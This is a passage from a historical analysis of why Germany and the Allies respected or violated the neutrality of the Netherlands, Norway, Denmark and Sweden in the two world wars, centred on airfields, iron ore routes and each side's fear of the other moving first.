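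On 16 March the Allies asked for the use of the Dutch merchant fleet, a request no neutral could grant. General Cornelis Snijders, the Dutch commander-in-chief, feared it would give Germany a pretext to invade. Two days later he asked the government to cancel all leave. It had done so in 1916, but this time it refused. On 20 March the United States and Britain seized the Dutch ships lying in Allied ports and promised to compensate their owners.

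According to Klinkert (2017), in *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)*, Ludendorff soon demanded in return the right to send military transports across Dutch territory, including Limburg. The Dutch foreign minister refused. The German envoy in The Hague was so worried about an ultimatum from Ludendorff that he personally explained to the Dutch prime minister how serious the situation was.

The prime minister turned to Snijders, who told the government on 22 April that the army could not defend the country against a major German attack. Snijders suspected that the Germans were bluffing, but ministers thought he sounded defeatist. His quarrel with them eventually led to his dismissal.

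The Supreme War Council, which coordinated Allied strategy, discussed the Netherlands on 25 and 27 April. It concluded that Dutch neutrality was a major Allied interest, because conquest would give Germany the coast, a naval base at Antwerp and the produce of Dutch farms. The Allies could offer the Dutch some guns, aircraft and ammunition, but hardly any troops. They preferred to let the Dutch make concessions, even though the gravel would strengthen German positions facing Allied soldiers.

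The Dutch and Germans reached a compromise on 29 April, probably because Germany's political leaders did not support Ludendorff's demand for military transport through Limburg. German trains could carry sand, gravel, timber, straw and oats through the province, and Dutch officers would check the loads.

Trade and diplomacy helped keep the Dutch out of the war, but in the spring of 1918 Germany's shortage of troops probably mattered more. Germany had begun a huge offensive in France on 21 March, the day after the Allies seized the Dutch ships. Klinkert judges that it could no longer credibly threaten to conquer the Netherlands. At most it could have attacked Zeeland.

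The crisis also exposed a weakness in armed neutrality. To defend the country against Germany, Snijders needed British help, and British troops could arrive in time only if the two staffs had planned together beforehand. The government had forbidden him such planning because Germany might find out and treat it as hostile. By August 1918 the Dutch attaché in London was nevertheless discussing detailed defence plans with British staff officers. Klinkert leaves open how far Snijders was undermining the government's policy.

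### How much the Dutch army deterred

After 1918 many Dutch officers and politicians said publicly that the army had saved the country from Belgium's fate. Officers had complained privately throughout the war about how poor the army was. Left-wing politicians denied that it had made any difference.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from German planning. The staff study of 1907–1908 treated Dutch resistance as a serious delay. When Romania joined the Allies in late summer 1916, Germany had to find troops for a campaign there. The German high command was nervous about the Dutch army, then the largest neutral army on Germany's borders, and preferred peaceful relations as long as it had no troops to spare.

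Much of this effect came from the army's speed. The Dutch began to mobilise before any other country in western Europe and had 200,000 men in position within three days. The Swiss and Scandinavians later sent large parts of their armies home, but Snijders refused to do so because foreign armies could reach the Netherlands so quickly. The terrain also helped. The Dutch could flood much of the low ground in front of Fortress Holland, the fortified area around the western cities, and the fighting in Flanders had shown the Germans how hard it was to attack across wet polders.

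Dutch resistance could deter Germany because it would take time and troops that Germany needed elsewhere. It could not have stopped a German army with plenty of both, as Snijders admitted in April 1918. The Dutch army also helped by convincing each side that the Dutch would resist a landing or an invasion by the other.

### Airfields

By the 1930s the Dutch coast had become valuable to air forces. In July 1934 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that Britain's frontier now lay on the Rhine. British planners called a German occupation of the Low Countries a special menace because they expected German aircraft to attack London from Dutch bases. In August 1938 a German air force assessment described possession of Belgium and the Netherlands as "an extraordinary advantage" in an air war against Britain and France. Prosecutors later read the passage out at the Nuremberg trial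 of Germany's leaders, and the history site PHDN reproduces the transcript.

Hitler set out the reasoning in his *Memorandum and Directives for Conduct of the War in the West* (1939), which he sent to his commanders on 9 October. Bombers flying from Germany's short North Sea coast had to make long detours to reach the industrial centre of England and its southern ports. Bombers flying from Dutch or Belgian airfields could take a direct route and carry an equal weight of bombs in place of the fuel they saved.

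The airfields would also have helped Britain and France. From them, Allied bombers would have had to fly barely a sixth as far to reach the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heart, as German bombers flew to reach important British targets. Hitler thought that losing the Ruhr's production would eventually bring down the whole German war economy. He admitted that neutral Belgium and Holland were protecting it, since bombers had difficulty reaching it and long-range guns could not reach it at all.

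Hitler had two reasons not to rely on this protection. He wanted Dutch airfields for his attack on Britain, which made the country's location highly valuable, and he did not expect Dutch neutrality to last. Dutch trade and colonies depended on British and French goodwill, so he thought the Allies could make the Dutch invite their troops in at any time. In the First World War, the same dependence on the sea had made the Dutch useful to both sides, because Britain could tolerate their trade with Germany while controlling it through the Netherlands Overseas Trust.

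### Why the windpipe was worth less

Moltke had wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral so that Germany could import goods through it, but Hitler's memorandum did not give trade as a reason to leave the Dutch alone. Hitler did expect trade with the Nordic countries to continue even in a long war. He hoped that an attack in the west would end the war quickly, in which case Germany would not need Dutch ports for long.

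Like Moltke, Hitler also prepared for a long war. Moltke had done so by leaving the Dutch ports open, while Hitler planned to use the Low Countries as a base for aircraft and submarines if the first attack failed to destroy the Allied armies. Germany could expect less benefit from open Dutch ports than in 1914, because the British had shown from 1915 onwards how tightly they could control goods going through Rotterdam, and Germany had been able to trade with the Soviet Union since August 1939.

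### Hitler's orders of 1939

Hitler was interested in Dutch airfields before the war began. On 23 May 1939 he met his senior commanders in Berlin. Mazal Library's *Extract from Minutes of Fuehrer Conference, 23 May 1939* (1939) lists Göring, Raeder, Brauchitsch and Keitel, the heads of the air force, navy, army and armed forces high command, among those present. Hitler told them that Germany must occupy the Dutch and Belgian air bases by force and ignore declarations of neutrality. If Britain intervened in a war over Poland, he said, Germany would have to occupy Holland "with lightning speed" and set up a defence line as far as the Zuyder Zee, the large inlet in the middle of the country (PHDN, 1945).

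Hitler publicly assured the Dutch in August 1939 that he would respect their neutrality, and repeated the promise on 6 October. The next day, in *Orders to Army Group B to observe the Dutch border* (1939), Brauchitsch told the army group to prepare to invade the Netherlands and Belgium "if the political situation so demands".

Two days after that, Hitler issued Directive No. 6, the formal order to prepare an attack through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. He wanted to defeat as much of the French army and its allies as possible, and to take as much of the Netherlands, Belgium and northern France as possible as a base for air and sea warfare against Britain and as cover for the Ruhr. According to Ziemke's *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, Raeder told Hitler the following day that the Belgian coast would be no use for submarines, and Hitler replied that the air force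 needed bases close to Britain.

It is unclear how much Hitler feared that the Allies would move into the Low Countries first. On 22 August 1939 he told his commanders that Britain and France would not violate Dutch and Belgian neutrality, but by 9 October he was saying that they were certain to do so. He may have changed his mind once Britain and France were at war with Germany, but he cited no new intelligence to explain the change, and he had been demanding the air bases there since May.

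Hitler returned to the subject in a speech to his commanders on 23 November. He called the Ruhr Germany's "Achilles heel" and said that a German response would come too late if the French army marched into Belgium first. In another passage that PHDN reproduces, he said that mines laid along the English coast would bring Britain to its knees, but that Germany could lay them continually only if it held Belgium and Holland. He also promised that Germany's excuses for breaking their neutrality would be less "idiotic" than those of 1914. He was planning the excuse while describing the Allied threat, which is a reason to be careful with his claims about that threat.

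### How much of the country to take

The German army was less interested in Dutch territory than the air force was. The army wanted to fight the French, so it needed to cross Limburg but had little need to take Amsterdam or The Hague. The plans changed several times in the winter of 1939–1940.

| Date | Stage of planning | Dutch territory to occupy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1939 | Directive No. 6 | As much as possible |
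| 29 October 1939 | Army's deployment order | Only the southern part of Limburg |
| 20 November 1939 | Directive No. 8 | The east, as far as the Grebbe line, and most of the Frisian islands |
| January 1940 | Revised plan | The whole country |

The German air force got the Netherlands put back into the invasion plan. The army's order of 29 October had left most of the country out, and Göring's staff objected that Britain could then land there and fly bombers from Dutch airfields. Keitel had already sided with the air force in a letter of 15 October, which PHDN quotes. He wrote that the more Dutch territory Germany occupied, the better it could defend the Ruhr, and that this must guide the army's choice of objectives even if the army had no direct interest in that territory.

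In *Directive No. 8, for the conduct of the war* (1939, online at Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project), Keitel reversed the earlier orders and told the troops to enter the Netherlands when the general attack began. Wherever the Dutch did not resist, the troops were to treat the invasion as a "friendly occupation". For the time being they would stop at the Grebbe line, a defensive position in the centre of the country, east of the best airfields for attacking Britain.

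The air force kept pressing for the rest of the country. Keitel (1939), in *Employment of the 7th Flieger Division*, passed on Hitler's request that the services consider landing troops on Walcheren, an island in Zeeland with the harbour of Flushing, or on another southern Dutch island that would help the war at sea and in the air. By 10 January 1940 Göring had fully persuaded Hitler, and the plan then covered the whole country.

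The air force had its own interest in the Netherlands, apart from the march to France. On 1 February 1940 its chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, suggested attacking Holland alone, arguing that this would be enough to improve Germany's position in the air war enormously. Five days later, officers discussed taking Holland, Norway and Denmark while guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality for the rest of the war. Alfred Jodl, the head of operations at the armed forces high command, recorded both ideas in his diary, which prosecutors summarised at Nuremberg (the transcript is again on PHDN). In 1914 no German planner would have wanted the Netherlands without Belgium, because Dutch territory only offered the army more room to enter Belgium.

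### Could the Dutch have prevented it?

In February 1933 the commander of the Dutch field army, Willem Röell, warned that the next war in western Europe would probably come through the southern Netherlands. He thought a strong defence there was essential to prevent it. But the Dutch had cut their defence budget for years, and in 1936 the prime minister and the chief of the general staff agreed to concentrate on Fortress Holland, even if this left the south weak. This opened a gap between the Dutch and Belgian defences.

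Klinkert shows that the weakness worried Germany as well as the Allies. In 1914 the Dutch army had seemed strong enough to protect Germany's flank. By 1939 German planners thought it too weak to keep the Allies out, so they regarded Dutch neutrality as a danger to the Ruhr. A stronger Dutch army in the south might have eased that fear, but the airfields would have been just as useful for attacking Britain.

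The Allied plans for Dutch territory that Klinkert describes depended on a German invasion. In October 1939 British officers went secretly to Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Flushing to prepare the destruction of the harbours and oil stocks if the Germans invaded. French planners added an advance to Breda, in the south of the country, to their plans for meeting a German attack.

The Dutch refused almost all joint planning, for the same reason as in 1918. They did leave sealed copies of their defence plans in London and Paris in November 1939, but the Allies could open them only after the Germans had attacked. In April 1940 the British military attaché called the Dutch attachment to outdated ideas "suicidal". His frustration was understandable, but Britain had told the Dutch that it would have no significant number of troops to send them. Closer cooperation would therefore have brought little help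 and given Germany an excuse to invade.

### Five days in May

Hitler repeatedly postponed the western offensive, partly because the air landings planned for Holland needed good weather. The Dutch military attaché in Berlin had an excellent German informant and kept passing on his warnings, so by May 1940 the Dutch government had been through several false alarms. Germany assigned most of its parachute and airborne forces to the attack on the Netherlands, along with at least a quarter of its combat-ready aircraft in the west.

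Germany attacked the Netherlands early on 10 May 1940. It justified the attack by claiming that the Allies were about to attack the Ruhr through Holland and Belgium, according to the newspaper report *Protection From Allied Invasion, Berlin Explains* (Papers Past).

The Dutch had relied on floods and fortified lines, but German parachutists flew over them and captured the bridges at Moerdijk, Dordrecht and Rotterdam. Other airborne troops landed at three airfields around The Hague, hoping to seize the queen and the government. The Dutch retook the airfields the same day and later shipped more than a thousand prisoners to Britain.

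In the south, a German armoured division drove through the weakly held province of North Brabant. It reached the Moerdijk bridges on 12 May, and the French troops who had advanced to Breda could not stop it. The next day the Germans broke through the Grebbe line, and Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers left for Britain.

By 14 May German troops were in the southern half of Rotterdam and threatening to destroy the city unless it surrendered. Negotiations were under way when the bombers arrived. Some turned back, but more than fifty dropped their bombs, and fire destroyed most of the old centre. The attack killed roughly 850 people and left about 80,000 homeless. The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht, and that evening the Dutch commander-in-chief, Henri Winkelman, surrendered all of the country except Zeeland, where French and Dutch troops fought on for several days. Dutch officers had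 told the British that the eastern side of Fortress Holland could delay a German attack for five days, which was as long as the main campaign lasted.

Germany now had the airfields, but the Dutch government in exile made most of its merchant fleet, one of the largest in the world, available to the Allies. Germany also lost the protection of neutral Dutch airspace, and on the night of 15 May about a hundred British bombers set out to attack targets in the Ruhr.

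## Norway, invaded in 1940 because each side feared the other would come first

When war began in September 1939, Germany was already benefiting greatly from Norway without occupying it. Much of Germany's iron ore came from mines at Kiruna and Gällivare in northern Sweden. For most of the year the ore could leave through Luleå on the Baltic, but ice closed that port from about December to April. In those months the ore went by rail to Narvik, an ice-free port in northern Norway.

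The ore ships sailed south from Narvik through the Leads, the passage between the Norwegian mainland and the islands off the west coast. Nearly all of this route lay in neutral waters, where British warships had no right to stop them. The Leads also helped German ships returning from the Atlantic to evade the British blockade. They could enter Norwegian waters inside the Arctic Circle and stay in them almost as far as the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, where German aircraft and submarines were nearby.

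On 2 September 1939 Germany promised to respect Norwegian territory, but warned that it would not tolerate a breach of Norway's neutrality by anyone else. Ziemke thinks Germany sincerely wanted Norway to stay neutral at that point. Hitler still assumed in his memorandum of 9 October that the Nordic countries would stay neutral.

Britain also gained from its dealings with Norway. In November 1939 Norwegian shipowners chartered their largest and most modern vessels to Britain. According to *Norway and the War*, a chapter of T. K. Derry's official British history of the campaign, this more than offset a later agreement that let Norway keep exporting to Germany at the 1938 level.

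### How much ore went through Narvik

The figures for the ore trade vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Million tons | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 22 | All German iron ore imports in 1938, as Britain estimated them |
| 9 | The part of those imports that came from Sweden |
| 10 | Swedish ore that Germany counted on for 1940 |
| 6 | Swedish magnetite ore that Germany imported in a year, according to Ziemke |
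| 2.5 to 3.5 | Yearly loss if the Narvik route closed, according to the German navy |
| 1 | Shortage over four winter months if the Narvik route closed, as Britain estimated it |

Ziemke's six million tons cover only one kind of ore and probably leave out much of what central Sweden shipped through Oxelösund. He says about half of this ore went through Narvik, which fits the range the German navy gave. The British figure of one million tons is lower because it is the shortage expected over one winter, whereas Narvik shipped ore all year.

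It is less clear how much of the Narvik ore Germany could have moved by another route. In a paper prepared in February 1940, the German high command planned to bring 2.5 million tons through Narvik that year and argued that Germany would miss its target if the amount fell to one million. Derry cites Swedish evidence that switching routes might have been technically possible. Raeder, head of the German navy, received the paper and does not seem to have concluded that losing Narvik would be a catastrophe.

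Closing Narvik would therefore have helped the Allies, but much less than stopping Swedish ore altogether. In November 1939 the British Ministry of Economic Warfare advised that Germany could not wage active war for more than a year without its Swedish supply. To cut off that supply, the Allies would have to reach the mines, and the railway to them began at Narvik.

### Why Germany left Norway alone in 1914–1918

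Norway had been a much less even-handed neutral in the First World War. It depended on Britain for coal, and Haug (2016), in *Norway*, describes how Britain used this dependence. In January 1917, during a cold winter, Britain stopped coal exports to Norway until it agreed to stop selling Germany pyrites, from which the Germans extracted copper. Later that year Norwegian shipowners put more of their fleet, the fourth largest in the world, into Allied trade in exchange for coal and better protection. A British diplomat estimated that Norwegian factories also supplied about 30 per cent of the nitrates France used in the war, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Foreign Policy (Norway)* (2024). In October 1918 Norway laid mines in its own waters to complete an Allied barrier across the North Sea.

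Germany retaliated at sea. Norway lost 889 ships and about 2,000 sailors, many of them to German submarines. In early 1917 the German naval staff completed a plan for war with Norway, in case Norway joined the Allies and gave Britain access to its coast. The German navy would have laid minefields and sent out the fleet, and airships might have bombed towns in the south. The army had no part in the plan, and Germany did not plan to invade.

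Haug attributes the difference between 1917 and 1940 to how German admirals thought about the sea. In 1917 they saw the Norwegian coast as a position from which Britain could control the North Sea and the exits from the Baltic. Because they were not looking for a way into the Atlantic, the coast had little positional value for them, and denying it to Britain mattered only if Britain came. Britain considered taking a base in south-western Norway but never did, perhaps because it was getting most of what it wanted without one.

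### The navy's search for bases

After 1918 some German officers concluded that this had been a mistake. Vice Admiral Wolfgang Wegener argued in a 1929 book that the fleet had spent the war guarding "the dead angle of a dead sea". He thought it could have used Norwegian bases to force the British blockade back from the line between Shetland and Norway to a much longer one from Shetland to Iceland. According to Amundsen (2005), in *Strategic Decisions and Implications of the German Assault on Norway in 1940*, war games between the wars supported Wegener's conclusions, and his ideas influenced Raeder.

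On 3 October 1939 Raeder asked his staff which places in Norway would make suitable bases, whether Germany could take them by force if the Norwegians refused, and whether it could defend them afterwards (Raeder 1939, *Extract from the Naval War Diary*). His stated aim was to improve Germany's strategic position, and he did not mention any British threat to Norway.

The answers were discouraging. The army's chief of staff objected that the terrain was difficult and the supply lines long. He added that the operation would take up all of Germany's war industry and halt submarine building, so Germany would gain bases but lack the submarines to use them. The naval staff itself was unenthusiastic. Germany had only 29 submarines fit for the Atlantic, and the big surface fleet that could make full use of a Norwegian base would not exist until after 1945. An occupation would also end the protection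 that neutral waters gave to German shipping.

Raeder nevertheless suggested Trondheim to Hitler on 10 October. Hitler agreed to think about it, but he was busy with the offensive in the west and took no action.

When Raeder came back to the subject, his reasons had changed. On 25 November he told his staff that Britain might respond to a German attack on the Netherlands by landing in Norway. On 8 December he told Hitler that it was important to occupy Norway, because ships carrying goods from there to Britain could travel long distances in neutral waters and were hard to intercept. Amundsen points out that Raeder also had the navy's position to think of, because the army and air force would get most of the resources in a land war against France.

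### Quisling's warning and the war in Finland

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Britain and France wanted to help the Finns, and the obvious route for troops was through Norwegian ports. Germany stood aside because its pact with the Soviet Union had placed Finland outside the German sphere of interest, and this turned opinion in Norway and Sweden against Germany. For the first time, there was a specific reason to expect Allied soldiers in Norway.

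Less than two weeks later Vidkun Quisling, a former Norwegian minister of war who led a small party modelled on the Nazis, arrived in Berlin. He told Raeder that the Norwegian government had secretly agreed to let the British occupy the country, and offered to have his own supporters hand over bases to Germany first. Raeder told Hitler on 12 December that Quisling had "made a reliable impression", according to the *Report of the Commander in Chief of the Navy to the Führer* (1939).

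Raeder also warned that Quisling might be pursuing his own interests. He said that if Germany seized Norwegian bases, the British navy would attack the ore traffic from Narvik, and that the German navy was not ready to counter such attacks for long. But he thought Germany should accept that risk, because if Britain occupied Norway, Sweden would fall under British influence and the war would spread to the Baltic. On 14 December, after talking to Quisling, Hitler ordered the armed forces high command to study how to take Norway.

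Quisling's claim that the Norwegian government was in league with Britain was weak. The German legation in Oslo did not believe it, although its naval attaché did, and over the following months Norway turned down one Allied request after another. German planners also came to doubt how much support Quisling had, and soon stopped relying on him. They told him about the invasion only on 4 April, five days before it began, and the information he gave them about the guns at Narvik was wrong. He mainly influenced Hitler, who came to think that a British landing was more likely and that a German one would be easier.

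Even so, Hitler told Quisling on 18 December that he would rather Norway stayed neutral. On 1 January 1940 Keitel and the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, agreed that Norway's neutrality was in Germany's interest unless Britain threatened it.

The naval staff argued strongly against an invasion when it reviewed the first study that month. It did not think a British occupation was imminent, and it believed that moving first would be strategically and economically dangerous and would deprive Germany of the safety of neutral waters. Raeder agreed that preserving the status quo was best, but he remained convinced that Britain meant to occupy Norway before long.

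These two beliefs are compatible. Raeder thought Norway was worth more to Germany as a neutral than as a base, so he would presumably have left it alone if he had trusted Britain to do the same. He had started the discussion by asking for bases, but by January his case depended on p, the chance that Britain would come first.

### The *Altmark* and the directive of 1 March

On 20 January Hitler put off the western offensive until at least March because of the weather, which gave the Allies more time to act in the north. A week later he took personal control of the Norwegian planning and gave it the code name Weserübung, or "Weser Exercise". The small staff that began work on 5 February had so little information that it used travel guides and tourist brochures. Ziemke cites this as evidence against the common belief that Germany had prepared the invasion long before.

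On 14 February the German tanker *Altmark* entered Norwegian waters on its way home from the South Atlantic, with about 300 captured British seamen on board. The Norwegians suspected what it was carrying but let it continue. Two days later British destroyers found it, and it took refuge in a fjord, escorted by two Norwegian torpedo boats. Despite Norwegian protests, the destroyer *Cossack* entered the fjord, and its men boarded the tanker and freed the prisoners after a short fight.

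The British took the *Altmark* incident as proof that Germany was using neutral waters for military purposes and that Norway could not stop it. Hitler concluded that Britain would no longer respect Norwegian neutrality. Each government had new reason to think that Norway could not keep the other out. On 19 February Hitler ordered his planners to hurry, and two days later he offered command of the operation to General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, who had served in the German expedition to Finland in 1918. Derry treats the incident as the cause of the effective decision to invade.

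Hitler's order of 1 March, the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Directive for "Fall Weseruebung"* (1940), gave the operation three aims: to prevent a British move into Scandinavia and the Baltic, to secure the Swedish ore, and to give the navy and air force "a wider start line against Britain". The text alone does not show whether the British threat or the bases mattered more. Hitler put the British threat first, but he had a reason to write the order that way, since he wanted to present the invasion as armed protection for Scandinavian neutrality.

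### What the Allies were planning

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, had wanted to stop the ore traffic since September 1939. He first proposed sending warships into the Baltic, but his colleagues rejected this as too dangerous. He then proposed laying mines in the Leads to drive the ore ships into open water. On 6 January Britain asked Norway and Sweden to accept British naval operations in Norwegian waters. They refused, and the cabinet was not yet willing to act without their permission.

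The war in Finland gave the Allies a better opportunity. On 5 February the Allied Supreme War Council approved an expedition for the middle of March. Its official purpose was to help the Finns, but on the way the main force would land at Narvik and follow the railway through Kiruna and Gällivare to Luleå, occupying the whole northern ore field. Five more battalions would take Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger. The British expected to have about 100,000 men in Scandinavia eventually, and the French perhaps 50,000. Only two of the first four brigades in the north were to go on to Finland.

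The plan depended on Norway and Sweden letting the troops through, but both again refused. On 12 March the Allies decided to try a landing at Narvik anyway and to continue only if there was no serious fighting. Finland made peace that night, so the Allies no longer had an excuse for the expedition.

Paul Reynaud became French prime minister on 21 March and pressed for action. A week later the Allies agreed on a smaller, two-part scheme. In Operation Wilfred, which Churchill named for being "minor and innocent", the British navy would lay two minefields in Norwegian waters and pretend to lay a third. Under Plan R4, troops would wait aboard ships and sail for Narvik, Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger once the Germans landed in Norway or clearly intended to.

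The planners expected the sea mines to provoke Germany into moving against Norway. They hoped that Norway would then accept Allied troops as protectors, and that the force at Narvik could go on to the Swedish iron mines. Raeder guessed this without having seen the plan. On 26 March he told Hitler that Britain would probably attack German trade in neutral waters to provoke a German move, and then use that move as its reason to land.

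Operation Wilfred, the British plan to mine the Leads along Norway's coast, would have hurt Germany even without the planned troop landings. The mines alone would have made a neutral Norway much less valuable to Germany, and Norway could not prevent this by keeping its promises to Germany.

The Allies were less worried than the Germans about arriving second. They mainly wanted the ore, and for most of the winter they believed that Trondheim and Narvik were out of Germany's reach. By early April they feared the Germans might reach Stavanger first or race them to Bergen. But when a neutral diplomat in Copenhagen reported on 6 April that ten ships were taking a German division to Narvik, nobody in London thought it possible. Ten German destroyers carrying about a regiment sailed for Narvik that night.

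### The race in April

Both sides missed their original dates. The Germans meant to be ready by 20 March, but ice in the Baltic delayed them. On 2 April Hitler set the invasion for 9 April, two days after the new moon. The dark nights would help hide his ships, and after 15 April the nights would be too short.

The British planned to lay mines off Norway on 5 April. They had linked the operation to a plan to float mines down the Rhine, which the French stopped supporting because they feared German air raids in retaliation. After three days of argument, the British laid the mines off Norway on the morning of 8 April, when German warships were already on their way up the coast.

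British aircraft had sighted some of these ships the day before, but the British naval command thought they were trying to break out into the Atlantic. It ordered the soldiers waiting for Plan R4 to leave their ships and sent the fleet to look for a battle at sea. The Germans landed the next morning.

The timing mattered because the two plans differed. German troops would land at all their targets on 9 April, whatever the Norwegians did. Allied troops would sail only after Germany reacted to the mines, and would land one to four and a half days later if the Norwegians offered no serious resistance. Britain and France presented themselves as defenders of small states and cared about American opinion, so fighting their way in would have hurt them politically. Hitler was less constrained by such concerns. In 1939 Britain had declared that it would treat an attack on Norway as an attack on itself,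 but it was already at war with Germany and had little left to threaten.

### How Germany could invade with so few men

Norway had a long coast, high mountains and poor roads, and the British navy controlled the sea between it and Germany. An ordinary invasion would have needed more than half a million tons of transport ships, which Germany did not have and could not have hidden. German planners instead put the first 8,850 soldiers on warships, in groups small and fast enough to arrive before the British could react. Their heavy equipment went ahead in merchant ships, some disguised as normal traffic to Murmansk. If a Norwegian port challenged the warships, the crews were to answer in English and give the names of British ships.

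The Norwegian army's weakness made such small landings worth trying. It had about 16,000 men under arms in April 1940, far fewer than the 56,000 listed in Golson's comparison of the neutral armies, a figure that presumably includes reserves. It could in theory mobilise 90,000, but its six divisions had to assemble separately around towns hundreds of kilometres apart. The Germans expected that taking Oslo, Narvik and the main ports between them on the first day would give them the equipment of eight of the army's sixteen regiments, nearly all its artillery and almost all its airfields before the reservists could reach them.

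In *Operation Weserübung and the Origins of Joint Warfare*, Hooker and Coglianese describe this inability to mobilise as Norway's critical weakness. The army's commander, General Kristian Laake, owed his post partly to his willingness to cut the military budget. On the day of the invasion he returned to his headquarters after the staff had left without him, and had to follow them by public transport.

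The operation required little of the German army. About 65,000 more men were to follow the first landings by sea and air, but most of them came from divisions that had never fought, and Hitler returned nearly all the airborne troops to the western offensive. The navy, however, had to risk almost its entire fleet. Raeder admitted on 9 March that the plan broke all the rules of naval warfare because the British fleet was vastly superior, but he counted on surprise to get his ships through.

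The surprise landings succeeded nearly everywhere except in the Oslo fjord, where old coastal forts sank the new cruiser *Blücher*. The delay gave the king and government time to escape inland, and Norway decided to fight. In Norway, unlike in Belgium, a larger standing army could plausibly have changed the German calculation. It might have held some of the other ports, or at least made Raeder less willing to risk the fleet on a surprise landing.

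### Denmark as a stepping stone

Germany invaded Denmark on the same morning, mainly to reach Norway. Raeder had asked in October about a base at Skagen, on Denmark's northern tip, and the naval staff later recommended bases there to control the Skagerrak. The aircraft supporting the Norwegian landings also needed airfields further north than those in Germany, and the two most important were at Aalborg in northern Denmark.

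The first planning staff thought the threat of occupation would make Denmark hand over what Germany needed. Falkenhorst did not want to rely on that, and on 28 February he proposed taking the whole country, which required about two more divisions. A parachute platoon and an airborne battalion were to seize the Aalborg airfields within two hours, while ground troops drove up from the German border.

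At 4.20 that morning the German envoy told the Danish foreign minister that Britain was about to occupy bases in Denmark and that Germany had to protect the country. The Danish government surrendered almost at once. At Nuremberg after the war, none of the German defendants claimed that any other belligerent had planned to occupy Denmark. Germany had reason to invade even without fearing a British landing there, because Denmark was easy to take and its airfields were useful for the attack on Norway.

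### Did fear of the Allies decide it?

The case that the German navy's ambition drove the invasion rests on dates. Raeder asked for bases on 3 October, months before the Allies had a plan to land. By late March the naval staff no longer expected a British landing soon, and Raeder told Hitler on the 26th that the danger was not acute. He still wanted to go ahead, arguing that Germany would have to do it sooner or later and that the preparations had halted all other naval operations. Jodl, at the high command, wrote in his diary on 13 March that Hitler was still looking for a justification. There is also no sign that Hitler knew about Wilfred or R4. Ziemke doubts that Hitler would have sent his fleet out if he had known that the British navy would be off Norway at the same time.

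The request for bases produced no action for two months. Hitler ordered the first study after the Soviet attack on Finland and Quisling's warning, and he sped up the planning after the *Altmark* incident. The officers who knew most about the bases' value to the navy thought Norwegian neutrality was worth more. Without a British threat, their objections would probably have prevailed.

Fear of the Allies therefore seems to have been necessary for Hitler's decision, though by April he no longer feared a landing within days. He correctly believed that Britain would keep trying to cut off the ore, and he now had a trained force, a finished plan and a few weeks of dark nights left. The navy's interest in bases explains why the plan was so far advanced by then. Amundsen goes further and argues that without Raeder's persistence the invasion would probably never have happened, and that personalities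 and coincidence mattered as much as strategy. That is plausible for the timing but less convincing for the risk to Norway, since the Allies had been planning to enter the country for reasons unrelated to Raeder.

The judges at Nuremberg rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defence. They found that the planners had at most wanted to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date. The law allowed preventive action only against an immediate danger, so even a real fear of the Allies would not have given Hitler a legal right to invade.

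### What the invasion cost Germany

Allied troops landed in central Norway within a week, but German air power helped drive them out by early May. The Allies did better at Narvik, which was almost beyond the range of German bombers. The British navy destroyed all ten destroyers that had carried the German troops there. Hitler came close to ordering the survivors to give up the ore port and accept internment in Sweden, but his generals talked him out of it. The Allies left in early June only because France was collapsing, and the Norwegian army surrendered on 9 June.

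German losses in the land fighting were light by the standards of the war, with 1,317 dead and another 2,375 men missing or lost at sea. The damage to the navy was much more serious. At the end of June it had only one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action, and Hitler was considering an invasion of Britain that summer.

Germany also had to hold the country. According to Amundsen, between 300,000 and 400,000 German troops stayed in Norway throughout the war. Hitler expected an Allied invasion that never came, and the garrison surrendered in May 1945 without having fought in any of the decisive battles.

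Most of the Norwegian merchant fleet escaped, and the Norwegian government requisitioned it in the spring of 1940 and put it to work for the Allies. Britain had already chartered the best ships in November 1939, so it gained less than it otherwise would have, but Germany lost any chance of using the ships that escaped.

The invasion secured the Narvik route and the bases for Germany. The route mattered less once Germany captured the iron mines of Lorraine in France a few weeks later. The bases were most useful in 1942, when German aircraft, submarines and warships used them to attack Allied convoys to Murmansk. They never gave the German navy free access to the Atlantic, and after its losses in the invasion the navy had few ships left to send there.

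General Walter Warlimont, who served on the high command's operations staff, later argued that Germany should have waited. If the Allies had landed in Norway, he reasoned, the German attack on France would have forced them to leave, and Germany could then have taken the country with smaller losses if it still needed to. The Allied withdrawal from Narvik supports his argument. But the argument depends on a quick victory over France, and in the winter of 1939–1940 the army's leaders were trying to talk Hitler out of attacking in the west.

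## Sweden, spared while it supplied both sides

The iron ore that made Norway worth fighting over came from Sweden, but neither side invaded Sweden in either world war. Sweden looked vulnerable in April 1940 because it had no ally, many of its aircraft were obsolete, and Germany had just attacked Norway and Denmark. If valuable resources were enough to attract an invader, Sweden should have fallen before Norway.

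Sweden was selling Germany the ore, so Germany did not have to conquer Sweden to get it. The supply would be in danger only if the Allies seized the mines or the Swedish government stopped the sales. Germany made both much less likely by occupying Norway and Denmark.

### What changed in April 1940

Before Germany occupied Norway, the greatest danger to Sweden came from the Allied plan to land at Narvik and take the ore fields. If Allied troops had reached Kiruna, Germany would have had strong reasons to fight them there, whatever the Swedes wanted. Once Germany held Norway, the Allies could not reach the mines by land without first defeating the German army in Norway. The mines still had a high denial value, but p, the chance that the enemy would get there first, had fallen close to zero.

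Germany could now also block Sweden's sea route to the west through the Skagerrak. The economic historian Fritz, in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, puts the western countries' share of Sweden's prewar foreign trade at 70 per cent. With most of that trade gone, the total volume fell by half. Sweden mined hardly any coal and had bought 38 per cent of its imports from Britain. It now depended on coal from German and Polish mines, all under German control. If Sweden held back ore, Germany could hold back coal, which would require far fewer resources than an invasion.

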